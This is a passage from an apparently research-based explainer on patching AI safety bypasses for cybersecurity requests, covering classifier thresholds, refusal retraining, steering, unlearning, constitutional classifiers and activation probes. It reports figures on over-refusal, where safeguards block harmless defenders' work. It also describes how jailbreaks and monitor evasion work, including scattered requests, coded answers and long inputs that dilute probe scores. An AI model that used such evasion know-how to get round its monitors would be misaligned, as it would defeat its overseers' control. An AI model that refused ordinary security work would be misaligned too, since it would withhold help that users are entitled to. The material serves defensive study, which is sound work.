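That leaves requests whose legitimacy depends on facts outside the text. The owner of the Python code might ask a model to scan it for common flaws, and so might a thief with a stolen copy. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a paper about AI agents that damage the interests of the people who deploy them, states the general problem formally. There can be an action c and two owners, O₁ and O₂, such that

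Harmful(c, O₁) ∧ ¬Harmful(c, O₂)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Forwarding an email to an outside address, for example, may be routine at one company and a leak at another. The paper concludes that a classifier with no information about the owner will miss some harmful actions. Strictly, a classifier could avoid those misses by blocking the action for both owners, so what it can't avoid is making one error or the other. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about filters that look only at content. They confuse what someone is requesting with whether that person has the authority to request it, and so must block either too much or too little.

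People can easily mistake a poor filter for this limit. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this to the guardrails' being unable to "distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. Siddik also treats this as a case where an attacker and a defender would submit the same material.

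The material was the same, but Hugging Face had a different task. It wanted to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Attackers have much less use for such a reconstruction, although one might ask for an analysis of malware to learn why it failed. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign. A filter that gave more weight to the task and less to the alarming commands in the log could probably have let most of this work through.

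A filter can also do more than allow or block a request. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tests eight models on 150 requests, split equally among benign, ambiguous and high-risk, and counts a "bounded" answer as a separate outcome. A bounded answer is useful but leaves out details needed to carry out an attack. For the parser, a model could write the length check and advise the maintainer to test it with long captions, without supplying the test. That would protect very little, since an attacker could work out what to try from the length check. A bounded answer protects more when the missing part is hard to produce, such as a working exploit.

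### Choosing a threshold

Most offensive requests are hard to separate from defensive ones but not identical to them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes classifiers developed for Google's Gemini models, explains that cybersecurity is especially difficult because harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. They also somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests, which are even more common. If a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap, any threshold will block some harmless requests, miss some harmful ones, or both.

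The compromise can be severe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful requests follow one with an average of 2 and the same spread. To miss only 1% of harmful requests, the developer has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below their average, at 2 − 2.33 = −0.33. That is below the average score of harmless requests, so the filter wrongly blocks most of them, about 63%.

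Suppose the classifier gets better evidence, perhaps by reading the model's answer as well as the request, and the average score for harmful requests rises to 4. The threshold for the same miss rate rises to 1.67, and the filter wrongly blocks only about 4.7% of harmless requests. The table also covers a developer who accepts a 10% miss rate, and a case in which harmful and harmless requests have identical text.

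| Distance between average scores | Wrong blocks if 1% of harmful requests get through | Wrong blocks if 10% get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical texts) | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 63% | 24% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Harmful requests are also rare, so the harmless requests a filter blocks can far outnumber the harmful ones. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a filter that misses 1% of them catches 99. With a distance of 2, it also blocks about 62,700 harmless requests, or roughly 630 for every harmful one it catches. With a distance of 4, it blocks about 48 harmless requests for every harmful one, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are still harmless.

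No threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones when their text is identical. Real traffic presumably contains some harmful requests like this and some that can be told apart. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful requests are word for word the same as ordinary requests to fix and test code, and that 5,000 harmless users send such requests. The developer can improve how the classifier handles the other 80, but to catch these 20 it has to block the 5,000 harmless users as well, which is 250 wrong blocks for each harmful request caught. Otherwise it has to tolerate the misses or get evidence from outside the text, such as a check on the user's identity.

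Alfano and colleagues' results give a rough idea of where a real monitor might fall in the table. They set their probe, which reads the model's activations, to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read only the text detected 72.7%. On the bell-curve model, those results correspond to distances of about 3.1 and 2.2. To miss only 1% of harmful passages, the probe would wrongly flag about 21% of the difficult harmless conversations, and the text-only model about 53%.

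These conversions are approximate, partly because the researchers counted whole conversations for one error and passages for the other. The results probably also make both monitors look more accurate than they are. An AI judge labelled the passages as harmful or harmless, and those it couldn't decide on were not counted, so the dual-use requests that are hardest to classify are the most likely to be missing. However, ordinary traffic contains many requests that are much easier to recognise as harmless than the difficult ones in this test.

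Developers also differ in how they weigh wrong blocks against misses. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted combination of the two, with the most weight on wrong blocks of ordinary requests unrelated to security. Anthropic leaned towards avoiding misses when it set up Fable 5.

### The safety margin

The same invented numbers illustrate the effect of Anthropic's safety margin. With averages of 0 and 2, a developer that cared equally about the two error rates would put the threshold at 1, halfway between the averages. It would wrongly block 16% of harmless requests and miss 16% of harmful ones. Adding a safety margin by lowering the threshold to −0.33 would stop 15 more harmful requests in the traffic of 100,000, but would also block about 46,900 more harmless ones. Anthropic's real margin must block a far smaller share of harmless requests across its whole user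 base, given how few Fable sessions fell back to Opus at launch.

A margin also makes bypasses harder, as Anthropic points out. One can think of a bypass as a way to give a request a lower score than it deserves. If a plainly harmful request would normally score 3, a bypass has to lower its score by 2 points when the threshold is 1, and by more than 3 when the threshold is −0.33. A bypass too weak for that request may still work on one that would normally score 0, inside the margin. Anthropic draws this distinction between a minor bypass and one that reaches the core harms, such as help with building a chain of exploits.

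The distinction is useful, but it can mislead anyone who takes a low score as proof that a request is harmless. The 15 harmful requests in the margin look innocent but might do as much damage as any others. A developer has to examine what the model produced to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic did this with the Amazon report when it checked whether weaker models could produce the same results.

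That check also explains an apparent contradiction. Anthropic called the Amazon bypass minor, although one of the outputs was code demonstrating an exploit, and Anthropic's own list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use. The bypass went past the margin when judged by the type of task, but it gave attackers almost no uplift. Anthropic's definition allows for this, since a minor bypass can reach some ambiguous requests. The four categories alone therefore can't determine how serious a bypass is.

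Anthropic can reduce wrong blocks by narrowing the margin, which lets more harmful requests through, or by getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports Anthropic's early finding that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, with safeguards the company considers equally robust. If both claims are right, a narrower margin alone can't explain the drop, because it would have made the safeguards less robust. The classifiers may have become more accurate. Anthropic may also have decided to allow some kinds of task it used to block, which would help someone like the parser's maintainer even if the classifiers were no better at recognising attackers.

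## How does retraining a model close a bypass, and what else does it change?

Anthropic patched the Amazon bypass with a classifier and did not change Fable 5. It could instead have trained Fable 5 to decline the requests used in the bypass. Retraining requires no separate system to monitor traffic, and the fix stays with a model that people download and run themselves. But training a model to decline one kind of request can also change its answers to many others.

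### From a reported bypass to a retrained model

Suppose testers find that a model will write ransomware if they put the request in an odd format. The developer starts by collecting prompts that got a harmful answer from this particular model, because prompts it already refuses need no repair. This can take a lot of sorting. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) sent 15,314 prompts from public collections of bypass attempts to eight open models, which anyone can download. An automatic classifier marked 6,380 of the 122,512 answers as harmful and responsive. The researchers ranked these, checked the worst by hand, and kept 400.

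The developer then writes variants: paraphrases, translations, misspellings, and other harmful requests in the same format. It keeps some out of training and saves them for the final test. These should include new requests as well as new wordings of old ones, or a model that had only memorised the training requests could pass.

Each prompt also needs a response for the model to learn. A stock refusal is simplest, but the developer can also use a partial answer or a safer model's reply.

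The developer then adds legitimate tasks to the training data. For the ransomware bypass, these would include harmless requests in the same odd format and ordinary questions about ransomware, such as how to restore files from a backup after an attack. Each is paired with a normal, full answer, so that the model learns not to refuse just because a request uses that format or mentions ransomware. After training, the developer tests the model on the bypass variants held back from training and on defensive work, and compares the results with the unpatched model's.

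### Balancing two losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. The basic objective for a patch has two parts:

L = L_refuse + λ L_keep

L_refuse is small when the model refuses the bypass examples. L_keep is small when the model still answers the legitimate requests properly. λ sets how much L_keep counts.

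An extreme case shows what λ can and cannot do. Suppose the model has no way to tell a bypass prompt from a legitimate one, as when an attacker and a software maintainer both ask for a test of the same security fix. It has to refuse both with the same probability, q. With the usual logarithmic loss, the objective becomes

L = −log q − λ log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 0, the model refuses everyone. If λ is 1, it refuses half of the attackers and half of the maintainers, and if λ is 9, a tenth of each. No value stops the attackers and serves the maintainers, so retraining has the same limit here as a filter. When the prompts do differ, training can make both losses small, and λ matters most for harmless requests that resemble the bypass.

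In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) show what happens when the second part is weak. The bypass they studied was a simple rewording of the request. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model at the time, on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data from about 900 to about 19,300. If every example counts equally, this is like raising λ from 2.3 to 49.

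| Ordinary conversations per refusal example | Harmful requests answered within 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 49 | 24% | 6% |
| 19 | 0% | 22% |
| 9 | 2% | 32% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 61% |

Retraining closed this bypass easily, but every version of the model that closed it refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. These were borderline requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, so the model would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests. The ordinary conversations in the training data came from a general collection and probably taught the model little about harmless requests on sensitive topics. A developer that added many of those should do better, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion also expected more data to improve the balance. The exact percentages are a poor guide to what a developer could achieve today, because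 the model is old and outsiders retrained it through OpenAI's public service.

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for prompts that get past the current version of the model and trains the model on them. This works against whatever the search finds. The simple rewording got past R2D2, an open model adversarially trained against one kind of automated attack, on 98% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the eight models in the main comparison.

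### Training on activations

Circuit breakers, a method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model based on its activations, whereas refusal training is based on the words it produces. One loss pushes the model's activations on harmful answers away from those of the original model until the two point in unrelated directions. Another loss keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the originals. A model trained this way tends to break off or produce nonsense soon after it begins a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. The researchers reported far fewer successful bypasses on two small open models, with general test scores almost unchanged.

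This suits disguised requests, because disguising the prompt doesn't hide the harm in the answer. It is less promising for the Amazon requests, where attackers and maintainers want the same answer.

### A patch small enough to send by email

Retraining a large model takes time, and distributing the result means replacing the whole model. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, leave the model's weights (the numbers set during its training) unchanged and put a short learned prefix before every prompt. The prefix has 50 positions, each holding a list of numbers like those the model uses to represent a piece of text, though the lists need not match any real words. Training adjusts only the prefix, which has about 200,000 numbers for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. It first adjusts the prefix so that the model imitates a safer one, then so that the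 model favours the safer model's answers over its own earlier ones. This took about 1.7 hours on one graphics processor and produced a 4.7-megabyte file.

The researchers tried the method on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (learned numbers), which they had first trained to follow instructions without regard to safety. Before the patch, the models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of 320 harmful requests. After the patch, they gave no unsafe answers. A written instruction to be safe lowered the rate only to 28% to 57%.

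The perfect score is hard to interpret because a model that refused every request would also have scored zero. For this prefix, Arif and colleagues measured blocking and the fluency of the text but not wrong refusals.

The researchers also trained a separate prefix to prevent toxic language and tested its side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including computer security. The computer security score stayed at 79% for Llama 3, but fell from 60% to 56% for Llama 2 and from 66% to 52% for Cohere's Aya-23. A patch unrelated to hacking thus considerably reduced security knowledge in one of the three models. Aya-23 also had the largest cut in toxic language, which suggests that its security score fell the most because the researchers had applied a stronger patch.

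Later patches can also undo earlier ones. With the toxic-language prefix, Llama 2 still produced toxic text for 43% of a set of difficult prompts. That rose to 58% after the researchers trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias as well, even though they kept mixing in the old examples. It reached 85% after a third round of training, this time on harmful requests. When the researchers instead averaged three separately trained prefixes, it was 99%. A developer that patches bypasses one after another would have to retest every earlier bypass after each new patch.

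### What PatchBench measured

Another way to patch a model without retraining it is to alter its activations as it runs. Researchers compare the activations when a model refuses with those when it complies, which gives them a direction associated with refusal. They then add some of it at chosen layers:

h′ = h + αr

where h is the original list of activations, r is the refusal direction and α is the strength of the push.

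Canesse and colleagues compared four versions of this idea. The simplest, AST, adds the same push for every prompt. CAST adds it only if the prompt's activations resemble those for known harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push for each prompt, and AlphaSteer calculates a push that should be close to zero for harmless prompts.

The researchers tested each patch on the harmful prompts that had worked against a model. They also tested it on 19 harmful variants of each prompt and ten harmless requests that resembled it, all written by another model. Five of the harmless requests kept the original prompt's structure but had an innocent purpose, and the other five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. The table gives averages for four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

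| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 1.6% | – |
| CAST | 72.5% | 19.7% | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.3% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90.2% | 48.5% | −16.5 |

The last two columns show that CAST barely affected the exam scores but made the models refuse about a fifth of the harmless neighbours, twice as many as AlphaSteer did. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points and raised refusals of harmless neighbours from 2.9% to 29.2%, so a developer who relied on the exam would have missed the increase in refusals.

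Cyber requests made up 36% of the failures in the whole benchmark and 58% of those for Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the four patches did more damage to similar but harmless requests on that model than on any other. Security requests may be especially hard to patch without this damage, or this model may be hard to patch whatever the topic. The published averages combine cyber with weapons and other crimes, so they can't show which explanation is right.

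The kind of mistake also varied. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless requests that were structured like harmful ones, and seldom those that only shared their vocabulary. On Gemma 3 4B, CAST made more mistakes over vocabulary. Vocabulary mistakes would be a particular nuisance for security staff, who can hardly describe their work without the words attackers use.

The problem persisted in a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer raised its refusal rate for harmful prompts from 18% to 79.7%, but also made it refuse a quarter of similar harmless prompts. CAST refused only 5.4% of the harmless prompts but stopped fewer than half of the harmful ones.

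Newer methods may do better. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed refusal direction with a system that tracks how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, compared with how it read the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, the system weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the activations. On three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it stopped more attacks on average than seven other defences and refused fewer harmless requests. Those requests came from two collections of innocent questions about sensitive topics, which are a fair test of overcaution but not of security work.

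### Training for safe partial answers

All of these patches try to produce a refusal. OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, which it trained to give as much of an answer as its policy allows. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe three responses that the model learns: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a second stage of training, each answer earns a reward

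r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone asks the model to turn a crash into a working exploit, and we score three possible responses with invented numbers. Providing the exploit gets h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Explaining how serious the flaw is and how to fix it gets h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour the explanation.

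Because the safety score depends on the answer, the wording of the request matters less. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, fully answered one request but refused another that asked for the same details in more suspicious language.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The version trained on partial answers was safer on dual-use prompts, and its safe answers were more helpful. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though the researchers thought the extra failures were probably minor. On 2,000 of the prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found its answers more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

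The researchers also compared the deployed models. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, but these figures at least show that it can work in a widely used product.

The results are encouraging for defenders, but indirect. The prompts included cybersecurity, but the scores combine it with other kinds of wrongdoing, and biology was the only dangerous field with its own detailed test. The helpfulness score also gives credit for good alternatives, so a high score doesn't mean that a defender completed the task. The method also can't help a maintainer who needs a test of a security fix unless the policy lets everyone have that test.

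### Removing the knowledge itself

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from the model, whereas a refusal leaves that knowledge in place. If unlearning works, an attacker who bypasses the guardrail still can't get the answer, because the model no longer contains it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The method has the same two-part objective as other retraining, but applies it to activations:

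L = ‖M_new(x_f) − (M_old(x_f) + c·v)‖² + α‖M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)‖²

M_old and M_new are the activations before and after unlearning, x_f is hazardous text and x_r is ordinary text. The direction v is the original model's activations when told it is a novice in some subject, minus its activations when told it is an expert. The constant c sets how far to push the activations along v. The first part of the objective moves the model's activations towards a novice's on hazardous text, and the second, weighted by α, keeps them unchanged on ordinary text.

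On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the four-option cyber questions fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is no better than guessing. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, accuracy on the cyber questions fell from 45.8% to 29.2%, and the MMLU score fell by about four points.

Zephyr kept its knowledge of college computer science but lost much of its introductory computer security, which was closer to what the method was supposed to erase. The researchers wrote that their method "unlearns too much". This is unsurprising, since one of the subjects in which they made the model a novice was penetration testing, which is many defenders' job. They used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected harmless text about security, but the method worked less well with material so similar to the hazardous text. The examples that would have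 protected defenders' knowledge also tended to preserve the hazardous knowledge.

The benchmark counts some of this loss as success. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) checked a sample of 128 of the cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. If Zephyr had kept its usual accuracy on such questions and guessed on the others, it would have scored about 28%. It scored 24.9%, which suggests that it also lost harmless knowledge.

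Later methods protect general ability better. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that redirects activations without changing the weights. It cut Zephyr-7B's score on the cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5% while lowering its MMLU score by less than one point. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, look for the parts of a model that matter most for the hazardous answers and edit only those. On Qwen3-8B, their method cut cyber accuracy from 61.7% to 39.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general tests. A cruder method that changed the whole model reduced cyber accuracy about as much but kept only 87.4% of general performance.

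These improvements are in general scores, where the 2024 method already did fairly well, and they don't show whether a model keeps more of its knowledge of defensive security. Das and Roy measured how far the directions a model uses for hazardous answers overlap with those it uses for general tasks, and got values between about 0.19 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Defensive security presumably overlaps with hacking much more than general knowledge does, so knowledge of it may be harder to keep.

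It is also unclear whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. The 2024 researchers could not read the lost answers from the model's activations with a simple classifier. An automated attack that got an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps still failed on the unlearned version after 2,500. But Das and Roy found that further training on the subject brought some of the knowledge back, though more slowly with their method than with others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that nobody can yet certify that a method has removed the knowledge. The possibility of bringing knowledge back is a serious weakness in open models, because anyone can retrain them. It matters less for a model like Fable 5, which stays on the developer's servers, unless the developer lets customers retrain it.

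Unlearning seems poorly suited to the Amazon bypass. Finding and fixing a flaw in unfamiliar code takes skill at reading programs, and a developer could hardly remove that skill and still sell a coding model. The 2024 researchers recognised that unlearning could harm defenders and suggested giving approved users the original model.

### Exams and real security work

The published tests of these methods measure lost usefulness with exam questions, chat requests and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They don't test whether a patched model can repair vulnerable code or investigate an intrusion, so they can overstate or understate the loss for defensive work. A model that has forgotten some facts about security may still fix bugs well, and one with an unchanged exam score may refuse to look at the code.

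A developer could test directly whether a patch weakens defensive work by giving the model the same vulnerable programs before and after the patch and counting how many it repairs. The developer should count refusals and faulty repairs separately, because adding legitimate examples to the training data may fix the refusals without restoring a skill that the patch damaged.

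## How does a new classifier close a bypass?

Unlike retraining, replacing a safety classifier doesn't change the model's skills. The developer therefore has to check only whether the new classifier stops the bypass and which harmless requests it blocks, not retest the whole model. If it blocks too many, the developer can switch back to the old one.

Developers of deployed models therefore often change a classifier first. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 only 18 days after the export controls took effect. Changing the classifier also left Mythos 5 unchanged for the defenders who used it. Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, so retraining that model would have changed both unless Anthropic had kept two versions.

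Classifiers can also stop more than a model's own safety training does. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a sample of red-teamers' attempts to get information about weapons of mass destruction on differently protected versions of Claude. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered that only to 14%. Adding a classifier that checked the requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second that checked the answers lowered it to 0.5%. The safety training was general, though, and retraining the model on these particular attempts would presumably have stopped more of them.

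The main drawback is that anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier.

### From a written list to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that starts with a plain-English list, called a constitution, of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In a version about chemical weapons, the blocked topics included purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones included common medicines and high-school chemistry. The researchers considered the list of allowed topics essential for limiting how often the classifier blocks harmless requests.

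Language models then turn the list into training data:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse anything, writes requests on all the topics and answers to them.
2. Another model removes any cases where the first one refused by mistake.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by having them translated, paraphrased and combined with known bypass techniques.
4. The helpful model also reads descriptions of known bypasses and invents new ones.
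5. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and answers, which they collect from contractors.

A developer can cover a new kind of request by editing the list and repeating the process. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish the four categories it has published, which range from ransomware to everyday debugging.

In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. The second had to work while the answer was still appearing on the screen. Its training minimised

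L = λ L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate pₜ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading the first t tokens (words or parts of words). BCE is a standard penalty for a wrong probability, equal to −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L_text, weighted by λ, keeps up the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text. Because the penalty applies at every token, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early, and the system can cut it off partway. It can't take back what the user has already read.

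Finally, the researchers set the thresholds. They tried many pairs, one threshold for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most bypass attempts within fixed limits on wrong blocks. For example, refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point. Such limits are also useful for a patch because they prevent a developer from closing a bypass by blocking nearly everything.

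The first prototype came close to doing that. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to bypass it, offering up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

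A later pair of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. The researchers tested it on bypass techniques and rewordings left out of the training data. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

The narrow subject helped limit wrong refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Wrong refusals also rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole, so the average understates the effect on chemists. A cyber classifier would presumably affect security staff in the same way.

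### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's next version, from January 2026, addressed two weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues had found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get an answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

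The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, the researchers first screened exchanges with a lighter check and passed on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so a developer can make that stage very sensitive without annoying many users.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, the simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to show how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

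A probe gives every token a score, and a few harmless tokens will score high by accident. The researchers therefore trained it on an average over the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

where zₜ is the raw score at token t and M is 16 (written as a small m in the subscript). A single high score hardly moves the average, but a harmful passage keeps it high for many tokens.

The training data caused another difficulty because it labeled whole exchanges rather than individual tokens. Two exchanges might start with the same harmless explanation of a Python library before one turns to malware. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where τ controls how far high scores dominate. The opening gets a low score, so it hardly counts.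 In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm counts heavily, so training strongly discourages it.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. Two separate language-model classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less.

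For a month starting December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues built.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found per million attempts |
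|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of this more than sevenfold drop came from something other than the new architecture. Their rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The reduction in computing is much clearer.

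Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal bypass. This is the best record of the four, but a single vulnerability is very little evidence. If the final version had been as weak as the one before it, red-teamers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts. If it had been as weak as the oldest design, the chance would have been about 12%, so an improvement over that design is more likely to be real.

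The probe alone caught bypasses nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The average refusal rate also obscures this difference, which matters to specialists.

### Probes for cyber misuse

These tests all concerned weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind has tried a similar arrangement on cyber misuse, where harmless and harmful requests are more alike. In the system Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe alone decides cases where its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the rest, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run, although the margins of error were wide.

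Long inputs were a particular problem, which matters because security staff often submit a lot of code at once. Suppose a file has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score 5 while the rest score 0. The average score is 0.01, so a probe that relies on the average will miss the harmful part. One of the Google designs uses the highest scores instead of the average, and it did better on long inputs. None of the designs did much to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts in response to the defence.

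Reflection AI's monitor has a short memory of the conversation and about 350,000 parameters. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million individually labeled passages, so it can give a harmful request a high score and the model's refusal a low one. A probe trained on whole conversations may have trouble separating the two. This could help a defender whose conversation contains one alarming passage, because the score can fall again afterward and a harmless answer can get through. With one extra graphics processor and 64 simultaneous users, the monitor slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

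Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Gray Swan, an AI security company, against Reflection's Beam model. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% without the monitor to 0.56% with it. The second figure is probably too low, because attackers can't adapt to the new defence in a replay. The researchers also counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the answer, when a user might already have read much of it.

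Developers can also use activations to decide which of a model's layers to skip. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) skipped the layers where bypass prompts differed most from ordinary ones. On an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been modified not to refuse requests, this blocked 78% of bypass attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be far too much for a commercial product.

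### From one report to a patch

A developer could also use a classifier to close a bypass like the odd format that got a model to write ransomware. The developer first repeats the reported request on the live system and records what each existing classifier did. Sometimes the classifier isn't at fault. One report against the 2025 prototype looked like a universal bypass, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An ordinary software fix can correct an error like that without making the model less useful to honest users.

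If the classifier did miss the request, the developer needs many more examples than the one in the report. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested five defences that were given as few as one successful example of each of six bypass techniques. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per technique, copying the style of the example but asking for different harmful things. The defences used these variants to protect OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models.

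The best defence was to retrain a classifier that read the requests. After training on one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of new attempts with the same techniques by 99.6%, and that of modified techniques it hadn't seen by 93.6%. Automatically written rules that searched for telltale text patterns also worked well on the original techniques, but they lost much more of their effect on the modified ones than the classifier did.

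Most of the benefit depended on having enough variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attempts across the two tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less.

The patch also had to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals of harmless WildChat requests rose only slightly. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the bypasses rather than just becoming stricter. But its new training data also included WildChat requests, which were probably not in the original classifier's training data, so this was an easy test. Developers would learn more by running the new classifier in the background on their own traffic, as Anthropic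 did with Sonnet 4.5, and counting wrong blocks separately for coding and security work.

These experiments suggest that a guardrail can be patched against disguised requests using very few examples. All six techniques disguised plainly harmful requests to get them past a guardrail, and they left patterns in the text that a classifier could learn. The modified techniques also came from the researchers' own list, so the tests don't show how well the patch would work against attackers who had studied it.

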